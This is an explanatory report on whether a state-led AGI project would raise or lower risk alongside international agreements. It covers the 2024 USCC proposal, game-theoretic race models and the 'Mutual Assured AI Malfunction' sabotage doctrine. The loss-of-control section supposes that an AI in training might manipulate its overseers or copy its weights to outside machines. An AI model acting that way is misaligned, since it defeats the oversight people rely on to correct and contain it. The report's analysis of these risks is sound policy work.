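# Whether a Government-Led Project to Build Advanced AI Would Reduce or Increase Risk Alongside International Agreements

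## What a government-led AI project is and which agreements it might sit beside

A government-led AI project is a programme in which a state directs the development of the most advanced AI through its own laboratory, a partnership it controls, or companies it has taken over. In the United States private companies do this work, but since 2024 several commissions, researchers and officials have argued that the government should take charge. Their usual models are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon. Their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work. Some look further ahead to superintelligence, which would be far better than people at the same work.

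Other people, and sometimes the same ones, want governments to agree on international rules for AI. The two ideas can conflict, since a state that wants to be first is reluctant to accept limits. They might also support each other, because a government may find it easier to promise restraint for a programme it runs than for companies it barely supervises.

### How far a state can go

A state can steer AI development without running it. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how it could do so through regulation. A company would notify its government before a very large training run, explain how it protects the model from theft, report on how it uses its data centres, and hand over safety-test results before release. These duties would depend on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point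 operations (FLOP). Belfield gives 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging threshold. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but governments can count chips before training, whereas they often learn what a model can do only afterwards. Chips also give the regulator leverage, because a firm that refused oversight could not gather enough of them for a frontier run, meaning one larger than any before it.

Partnerships involve the state more, since it pays for the work, sets its aims and perhaps hosts it. The most state involvement comes with a single project under direct government control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines this case without taking a position on whether it would be wise. It describes a legal route to such control without ownership. Under the Defense Production Act, a US law on procurement for national defence, the president can compel companies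 to accept contracts and control the distribution of scarce materials and services. A government that used those powers to monopolise the necessary computing would in effect ban frontier training anywhere else. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership of AI companies, which is one of several routes to a government-led project. Centralisation means merging several leading developers into one project, whoever owns it. Two private laboratories could centralise by merging without government involvement, while a state could fund five rival programmes without centralising them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after a dispute in early 2026 between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic,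 warns that talk of "nationalisation" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

"Manhattan Project for AI" is even more ambiguous, because people have used it for nearly everything on this range. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who brought the idea to the US-China commission, told Axios (2025) that it meant contracts with AI companies. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, applied the label to several parallel programmes in its *Memos to the President*. The research group Forethought uses it as an example of centralisation in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, while *Soft Nationalization* treats it as a model of nationalisation that is unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding. These plans would have different effects, since contracts would leave the companies racing one another with more money, while a merger would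 end that race at home and put a single organisation in control.

### The commission's recommendation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a case for a state project in essays published in June 2024. The idea reached Congress through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November 2024, the commission asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members voted for the report, which made 32 recommendations, and they listed this one first among the ten they thought most important.

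The commission attached only two specific measures to its recommendation. It recommended that Congress give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the top grade in a system that obliges American suppliers to fill certain defence orders ahead of others. The recommendation contains no sum of money, no lead agency, no rule on who would own the resulting models, no safety requirement and no role for talks with China. On the day of publication, the Reuters reporter Anna Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed public-private partnership but gave no specific investment strategy. Kuiken later confirmed to Axios that the commissioners had "sort of left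 that to the executive branch".

In the chapter that contains the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC judged that the United States led in advanced chips, cloud computing and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. The case for urgency was that China might surprise the United States despite this lead. After the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry, Kuiken told Axios that Washington should assume such a surprise could come at any time and should not wait for the intelligence services to warn it.

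The commissioners behind the best-known proposal for a government-led project were sceptical of negotiating with China, the rival the project was meant to beat. They acknowledged that the US and China had agreed in late 2023 to limited cooperation on AI and other matters, but said China had kept trying to weaken American policy without changing its own behaviour. Their USCC report also described Beijing's offers of dialogue on narrow shared interests as an attempt to derail US competition policy.

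### First objections, and the "moonshots" of 2025

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the report the same day in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He looked for evidence behind a commissioner's remark that China was "racing towards AGI" and found none. The 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that America race for it. China's 2017 AI plan does aim at world leadership by 2030, but Lovely reads its targets as ordinary industrial policy. He also pointed out that the commission defines AGI inconsistently, first as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every cognitive domain, and then as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different goals, and the government would need to decide which one to fund.

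A day later, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024) raised a different kind of objection, calling an AGI race "a suicide race". Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He argues that a system better than people at thinking in general would also be better at AI research, and could therefore improve itself. He says that nobody has a reliable way to control such a system and that a race leaves no time to find one, so even the winner would not control what it had built. He wants the United States to build narrower "Tool AI" instead.

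When Axios asked Kuiken about the worry over control, he answered that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese. His answer addresses who should hold AGI, but Tegmark's point was that perhaps nobody can control it. Tegmark overstates his case, though, when he claims a scientific consensus. Hastings-Woodhouse finds little agreement among scientists about how hard advanced AI will be to control, and much of the case for or against a project depends on that difficulty.

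In January 2025 SCSP offered a fuller design in a memo. It argued that because AGI is not purely a matter of hardware, the United States could pursue several "moonshots" at once and raise its odds by trying different approaches. One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, led by a general and overseen by the president's AI adviser. On Lovely's question, the memo names two Beijing institutes that openly aim to build AGI, which is evidence of Chinese interest but hardly of a crash programme. The memo recommends international cooperation on AGI security, including joint research and shared norms, but also requests options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems.

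In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025), a former US diplomat and a former chief AI officer at the Pentagon, propose an AGI programme as ambitious as the Manhattan Project but modelled on Apollo. Each of those programmes, they write, cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, or some $100 billion at today's scale. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single weapon, whereas Apollo was public, civilian and useful in many fields. They expect an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to concentrate power, feed public suspicion and provoke a contest in building power plants and data centres that China could win. Their proposal includes careful diplomacy with Beijing, but they offer no evidence that Beijing would believe an American AGI programme was peaceful because Washington called it civilian.

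### Four risks

Barnett and Scher (2025) sort the dangers of advanced AI into four groups in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, and the definitions here are close to theirs.

The first risk is war between states. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI may sabotage or attack the rival's programme before that happens, and a government that already has the advantage may use it against its rivals.

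Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or reverse. It need not wait for a product launch. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a system still in training, or in use only inside the laboratory, might manipulate its overseers or copy its own weights to outside machines. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model.)

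Misuse or theft covers people using AI to do harm, such as building biological weapons, and stealing the weights of a model that would help them do it. Security is among the stronger reasons for involving the state. The research organisation RAND grades AI developers' security from level 1 to level 5. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no company had reached level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. A company would probably need help from its own government's agencies to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

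Concentration of power means a few people gaining control of a state, or the world, through their control of advanced AI. They could be company executives or government officials. Barnett and Scher use a broader category, "lock-in", which covers any lasting harmful order, such as a stable global dictatorship. Forethought tentatively guesses that merging the Western projects would be a mistake because of the risk of concentrated power, although it calls the overall balance very unclear.

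### Kinds of agreement

The proposed agreements differ mainly in how much they require of states, and therefore in how much verification (checking that the other parties comply) they need.

An incident channel is an agreement between governments to warn one another when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm, so that nobody mistakes an accident for an attack. It is the least demanding kind of agreement because a state can join and still race to build advanced AI.

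Shared testing standards commit governments to examining models in comparable ways. Belfield proposes gradually turning the network of government AI safety institutes, which linked ten countries and the EU in 2024, into an international agency. He models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would likewise spread the benefits of AI and monitor safeguards, and would eventually inspect data centres.

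Limits on training would directly constrain a race. States might cap the compute in any one training run, or forbid runs that inspectors had not approved. To enforce such limits, Belfield proposes a counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips. A registry would track each chip, and auditors would make random checks. He thinks this is feasible because, for many steps in the chip supply chain, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. He concedes that the scheme would be much less appealing if developers learned to get the same results with far less compute, or to spread training over many small sites.

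The main fear with such limits is breakout, in which a party leaves or breaks the agreement quickly enough to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. Doubt alone can undo an agreement when each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it doubts that the other will hold back. Strategists call this a trust dilemma, stag hunt or assurance game.

A halt would stop frontier AI development everywhere until researchers could justify confidence that it could resume safely, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favour a halt, distinguish it from the "off switch", the technical and legal apparatus that would let governments impose one. States could build the off switch now and argue later about whether to use it.

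Joint development differs from the other agreements because it is also a project, a single multinational one that several governments sponsor and oversee. Membership matters a good deal. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a coalition of democracies that would promise outsiders a share of the benefits and respect for their sovereignty. If China were excluded, it might see such a coalition as much like an American project with more members.

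### Project and agreement together

Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures on four risks. They judge that moving from today's light regulation to a US national project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low, raise the risks of war and lock-in from middling to high, and leave the risk of loss of control high. They rate a halt as low on every risk except lock-in, which they rate as middling. In the fourth future, states hold one another back by threatening sabotage. These ratings are the opinions of two committed researchers and are not based on measurements. None of the four futures is a national project operating under an agreement, although Barnett and Scher do ask how a project might change course towards an agreement.

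Other proposals contain parts of that missing case. Hastings-Woodhouse would place a unit inside the project to develop ways of verifying limits on AI, and would keep open the option of abandoning the race. Belfield's plan for a US-led allied project includes agreements with adversaries, but only in the fifth and last phase, after the allies have expanded their project and absorbed the others.

The table sets the two choices against each other. "Agreement" here means one that includes rival states, above all the United States and China.

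| | No agreement between rivals | Agreement between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **No government-led project** | Companies compete to build advanced AI under whatever rules each country sets for itself. | Companies build AI within limits that rival governments have settled together and can check, or stop if those governments call a halt. |
| **Government-led project** | A state drives its own programme to get there first, and its rivals respond as they see fit. | A state runs its own programme, or shares one, within limits that its rivals can check. |

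The question is how the bottom-right cell, with both a project and an agreement, compares with the other three on each of the four risks.

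## Game-theoretic models of racing and restraint

Researchers have tried to answer parts of that question with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A model lists the players, their options, and a payoff for each outcome, which is a number for how much a player values it. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The models below deal with rivals who race or hold back. They include factors that a government-led project or an agreement would change, such as the number of rivals, their hostility and what they know about one another, but none includes a government-led project as such.

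### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

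A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The ceiling µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

In the simplest case no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to real AI research, where organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Suppose there are n teams and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins it has now made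 its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore

1 − µ/(en)

as long as µ is smaller than en. Above that point every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

The following numbers illustrate the formula and are not estimates of the real odds. If µ = 1 and two teams regard each other's victory as a disaster, each chooses a safety level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero. With five teams at the original level of enmity, disaster follows 80 per cent of the time.

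Knowledge of teams' capabilities increases the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be cautious, but weak ones take large risks. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a leader with a close rival takes large risks. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, either kind of knowledge raises the probability of disaster from one half to two thirds. Adding teams also increases the risk in most cases. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field makes a weak, risk-taking team less likely to win.

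### Merging the teams at home

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. A national project would merge groups in only one country. Suppose four American laboratories and one Chinese laboratory are racing, and the US government merges the four American ones. The number of teams falls from five to two, and on the round numbers above the risk falls from 80 to 50 per cent. All the remaining risk comes from the rivalry with the Chinese laboratory, which the merger does not end.

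That calculation assumes that enmity stays fixed, which is doubtful. The model gives every team the same enmity towards every other, but American companies presumably mind losing to one another less than a government would mind losing to a hostile state. Enmity and the number of teams affect risk only through their product, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 run the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. A merger that turned a commercial contest into a contest between states could therefore raise enmity enough to cancel the benefit of having fewer teams.

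In the model, the merged team is also no more capable than a single laboratory. If pooling staff and computers lengthened the American lead, and both sides knew it, the leader could take more safety precautions. If China responded with a crash programme and closed the gap, the leader would cut back on them.

An agreement would reduce risk mainly by lowering enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, and they add that coordination might let teams escape the dangerous equilibrium. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement halves enmity from 1 to 0.5 and a project merges five teams into two without raising enmity. The risk is then 80 per cent with neither, 60 per cent with only the agreement, 50 per cent with only the project, and zero with both. A multinational project that included every serious contender would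 reduce risk more than a merger into two teams, since a team without rivals gains nothing by cutting safety. These calculations cover only accidents with the winner's AI, not war or concentration of power.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues let the highest score win for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of their set-up, with two states in place of n teams, but add luck. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

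exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives the leader a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 5 and 98 per cent when m is 20. Low decisiveness fits a young field in which nobody knows which ideas will work. High decisiveness fits the last stretch of a field that researchers understand well.

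More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up the same amount of safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. The race to build the atomic bomb became more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. They were also concealing their results and, by this account, giving less weight to safety.

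Emery-Xu and colleagues compare secret races with open ones and find that openness can raise or lower risk. A state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, which lowers the risk, but two states that learn they are level may both cut precautions to get ahead. Openness is safer when decisiveness is low, because the first effect is then stronger, while secrecy is safer when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, secrecy becomes safer at a decisiveness of 6. Nobody can say where AI falls on that scale, and the researchers say that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

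They also describe a case in which secrecy did harm. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By the time the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. Credible information might have prevented that race. But the researchers chose this case and three others to illustrate their model, so the model's fit with these cases is weak evidence that it is right.

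A secret national project resembles the model's private race, while an agreement with inspections is closer to the open one. Early inspections might reassure both sides. Late inspections that revealed the two programmes were level could make each side hurry, unless the agreement also limited what the sides could do next. Shared testing standards may have this weakness, because they would reveal capabilities without restricting training.

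Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety counts. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, the risk rises, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version describes two national programmes better. The risk rises further if one state cares less about a disaster, as they suggest autocracies may. A democracy racing against such a state chooses less safety than it would against another democracy.

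A long lead may be less reassuring than the Armstrong model implies. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a state would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in 2021 work by Stafford and others, a wider gap increases risk when enmity is high. So a national project that pulled ahead of a bitter rival might make that rival more reckless.

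### The Manhattan Trap

These models assume a race and are used to study how recklessly the rivals will run it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether states should race at all. The paper, published in December 2024, a month after the USCC's recommendation, starts from two assumptions that they attribute to people who want to race.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds two assumptions should fear a race to superintelligence, though they do not defend either assumption. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That requires a way to defeat nuclear deterrence and a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. The second is that states are rational, understand what is at stake and care above all about survival.

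The most immediate danger is war, because a state whose nuclear deterrent is about to become useless has reason to attack the project responsible. Katzke and Futerman see three ways war might be avoided. The rival might not grasp the significance of superintelligence, but then it is not racing and the United States has no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, which they think unlikely given its size. Or the rival might expect to win the race, but that implies a race so close that neither side has time for safety.

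They take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but argue that the military assumption makes it both worse and more probable. A system able to overwhelm every army would threaten its makers' survival if it escaped their control. The sudden progress that could produce such a system would also leave little time to develop controls for it.

The last danger they describe is concentration of power. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over foreign states, so a project meant to protect liberal democracy from China could end it in the United States.

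If these dangers are serious enough, both states would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They see a trust dilemma instead. Their sample payoffs are 10 to each state for mutual restraint, 1 to each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table, in the usual order with the row player's payoff first, has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make restraint the best choice in every case. Their text makes the intended meaning clear.)

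In their account, danger alone does not stop a race. They imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If the government regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build superintelligence. It will hold back only if it is confident enough that China will too.

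### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. They are one state's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is therefore the better choice when p is above one half. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the threshold falls to one ninth because mutual restraint is worth so much more to both sides.

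Raising the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 1 + 4p and restraint 4p, where p is the probability that the rival holds back, so racing is better by 1 whatever the value of p. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back.

A national project could change several of these payoffs. If it made a lone racer faster or its victory more secure, the payoff for racing alone might rise from 3 to 3.5, and the country running the project would need a two-thirds chance that its rival would hold back to justify restraint. The rival might also fear holding back more against a state programme than against a group of companies. If its payoff for holding back alone fell from 0 to −1, it too would need a two-thirds chance. If both changes applied to both sides, each would need to be 80 per cent sure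 that the other would hold back. Conversely, a government that came to see victory as hollow, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman give, might value racing alone at 2, and a one-third chance would then be enough.

Verification would change p by giving each side better grounds for believing that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman contrast it with a binding commitment, which changes the payoffs themselves. A shorter version of their argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), concludes that the worse a race would be, the less perfect verification has to be.

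Fast detection can help even when racing alone is worth 5. If the rival discovers the cheating in time and starts racing too, the cheater ends up with 1. If this happens with probability d, cheating has an expected value of 5 − 4d, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint once d exceeds one quarter. Detection only deters cheating this way if the rival can still catch up after the discovery, which is why breakout is so important in the design of agreements.

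A national project can also raise or lower p. A government that runs the only frontier programme in its country can promise restraint for the whole country, but if it runs the programme in secret, the rival has little reason to believe the promise.

One published objection to the trust dilemma is that it treats citizens and the state as the same player. Mutual restraint may be best for the citizens of both countries, while racing alone is best for a state that seeks power. On this view, racing alone in the example is worth 3 to citizens but 5 to their leaders. The objection particularly weakens the argument about the third of Katzke and Futerman's dangers, concentrated power, because the officials who would hold that power may not see it as a harm, even though citizens would lose by it. It does less to weaken the arguments about war and loss of control, since leaders would suffer with everyone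 else. A related complaint is that commercial pressure at home can outweigh a government's interest in cooperation. A government-led project might reduce that pressure, but it would also leave the decision to the officials whose motives are in question.

### When the prisoner's dilemma returns

The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) expresses the dispute as a condition that either side can check against its own beliefs. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still arrives first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

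If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, for an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c. If c is larger, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, and the game has the structure of the trust dilemma.

With illustrative values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 2, so a shared cost of 3 makes restraint possible. If a national project makes acceleration so effective that x falls to 0.1, the gain rises to 3.2, which exceeds the shared cost, and the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. A more effective project can therefore make an agreement fail that would otherwise have held, even though AGI is just as dangerous as before.

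This model assumes that a second reckless programme adds no danger to the first, so a country whose rival accelerates bears c either way and always accelerates too. Emery-Xu and colleagues' version with two risky programmes suggests that the second does add danger. If that is right, a country has somewhat more to gain from holding back alone.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain in this version if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, and if each side can punish cheating by racing from then on. A project that brought AGI closer would leave less time for such punishment to take effect.

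Root (2026) reaches a different conclusion about repeated play in a second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. His model begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

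In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning safely and D is the harm from doom. For someone who thinks doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if they think doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if they think it is 99 times as bad.

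That formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival. The post presents this as an answer to people who argue that restraint is impossible because a Chinese victory would be horrific. The answer is incomplete, because the severity of losing still affects how much trust each side needs. In the worked example, lowering the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to −4 leaves a trust dilemma in place, but each side's required confidence in the other's restraint rises from one half to five sixths.

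### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to find when restraint would be advantageous. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

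In this model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. Four other quantities matter: the gap in capability between the frontrunner and the laggard, the winner's advantage W (from 0 to 1), the cost of catastrophe C, and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Payoffs are scaled so that a safe win is worth 1. C can exceed 1, so a state may fear catastrophe more than losing, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a disaster is never worse than the worst defeat.

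These quantities determine which of four "worlds" the states are in. In Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

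Under the formulas in the appendix, a mutual pause between two equally capable enemies with W = 1 and low uncertainty is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For a state to pause even while its rival races, it must consider catastrophe about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. When uncertainty doubles, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is unsure of winning has less reason to race.

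A state will join a mutual pause only if it thinks catastrophe is bad enough compared with how good winning is. Between equals, the threshold for this ratio is 1.6. If one state has enough of a lead that it would win 73 per cent of the time if both paused, its threshold falls to 0.4, but the laggard's rises to 2.8. If both sides think catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, a pause that was stable between equals now collapses, because the laggard would rather gamble. Roussel and colleagues associate all-out racing with near-parity, but in their formulas a moderate lead makes a mutual pause harder to sustain than exact parity does. An American project that aimed to negotiate from strength could therefore make Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less willing.

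When both states observe the "moratorium" in this model, one of them still wins and collects the benefits, but does so safely. That is closer to a slow race under strict safety rules than to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. The result may therefore apply more to two national projects under a shared agreement than to the ban that the paper's title suggests.

The 15 per cent figure is also less well supported than it looks. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and on an older survey's estimate of a 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Their model also uses the same number for the speed a state gains by racing, though there is no evident reason why the danger and the speed gain should be equal.

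The argument that a pause is becoming more plausible is based on signs of rising concern: open letters, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatens humanity, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of government safety institutes. These show that many people worry about AI, but not how American or Chinese leaders weigh a catastrophe against winning, which is what C stands for. The government actions cited also date from 2023 and 2024.

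### Payoffs that nobody has measured

No researcher has measured how much Washington or Beijing values mutual restraint, or how much worse they think it would be to lose than to race. In all of this work, the modellers choose the payoffs, and their conclusions follow from those choices. Someone who shares Kuiken's preference for an American AGI over a Chinese one can assign a high payoff to racing alone and find that racing is always the better choice, while someone who shares Tegmark's view that even the winner would lose control can assign it a low payoff and find a trust dilemma, or a game in which nobody should race. Both can do the algebra correctly, and game theory cannot settle how controllable superintelligence would be.

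Most of the models also assume that both sides see the danger in the same way. Abraham and colleagues make this assumption, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for future work. But diplomacy may be hardest when Washington fears loss of control and Beijing does not, or the reverse. One side would then be in a trust dilemma, while the other would have strong reason to race regardless of any reassurance from the worried side. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two rational states could trust each other largely because each knew the other was rational, but each would also need to know how much the other values winning alone.

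These models also do not compare all four combinations of project and agreement across all four risks. The models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. calculate only the risk of a disaster from poor safety, and states in the Emery-Xu model cannot make agreements. Katzke and Futerman discuss war and concentrated power at length, but they use both only to justify certain payoffs in their game. None of the models calculates how likely a national project is to provoke an attack or a coup.

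These models show which facts a government would need before relying on an agreement. The most important is whether its rival would prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. A rival with that preference has a strong incentive to hide it.

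## Strategic analysis of how rival states would respond

In most of those models, a state can only race or hold back. A real state that saw a rival pulling ahead could also try to stop the rival by spying on its programme, sabotaging it or attacking it. Since March 2025, security analysts have argued over how likely such attempts are and whether a national project would make them more likely. Their conclusions are judgements, based mostly on nuclear strategy and on what governments would want.

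### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would intervene in such a project. According to the paper, a state with sole control of superintelligence could overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and a state that lost control of it would put every other country in danger too. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and to act before it finishes.

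Rival states would probably begin with espionage. Once a rival's spies knew what to target, they could blackmail insiders into tampering with the training data, or hack the training run so that the finished model performed poorly. If covert methods failed, the rival could launch overt cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling or power supply, then strike the buildings themselves, and in the extreme threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. They think MAIM already describes the world, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

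On this view, the USCC's Manhattan Project would defeat its own purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues picture the United States gathering chips and researchers in a desert compound with the declared aim of dominance. Satellites would spot the compound, missiles could reach it, and China would have no reason to wait for the result. In their TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they asked American readers to imagine China in the lead and close to superintelligence. An American official who would want to sabotage that project has little reason to expect China to refrain from sabotaging an American one.

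Instead of a Manhattan Project, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend deterring bids for dominance by threatening sabotage, keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and competing with China in the ordinary economic and military uses of AI. To keep the deterrence stable, states would tell each other how they would escalate and build data centres far from cities. Inspections and jointly held off-switches could follow. Hendrycks and colleagues leave open the possibility of eventually building superintelligence, but they would let AI systems take over AI research slowly, under the supervision of several governments. This is closer to joint development than to a national race.

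The argument holds only if rivals can see the project's progress, damage it, recognise when it has gone too far, and keep the resulting conflict limited.

### Seeing the project and damaging it

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a rival's AI progress is hard to observe. Foreign governments can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data, which leave much less physical evidence. DeepSeek built its R1 model with far less infrastructure than American developers were using, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials in Washington. Arnold adds that a breakthrough may come faster than an intelligence service can confirm it. Spying is also hard to distinguish from theft, since an agent who reports on a rival's progress can also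 steal its methods.

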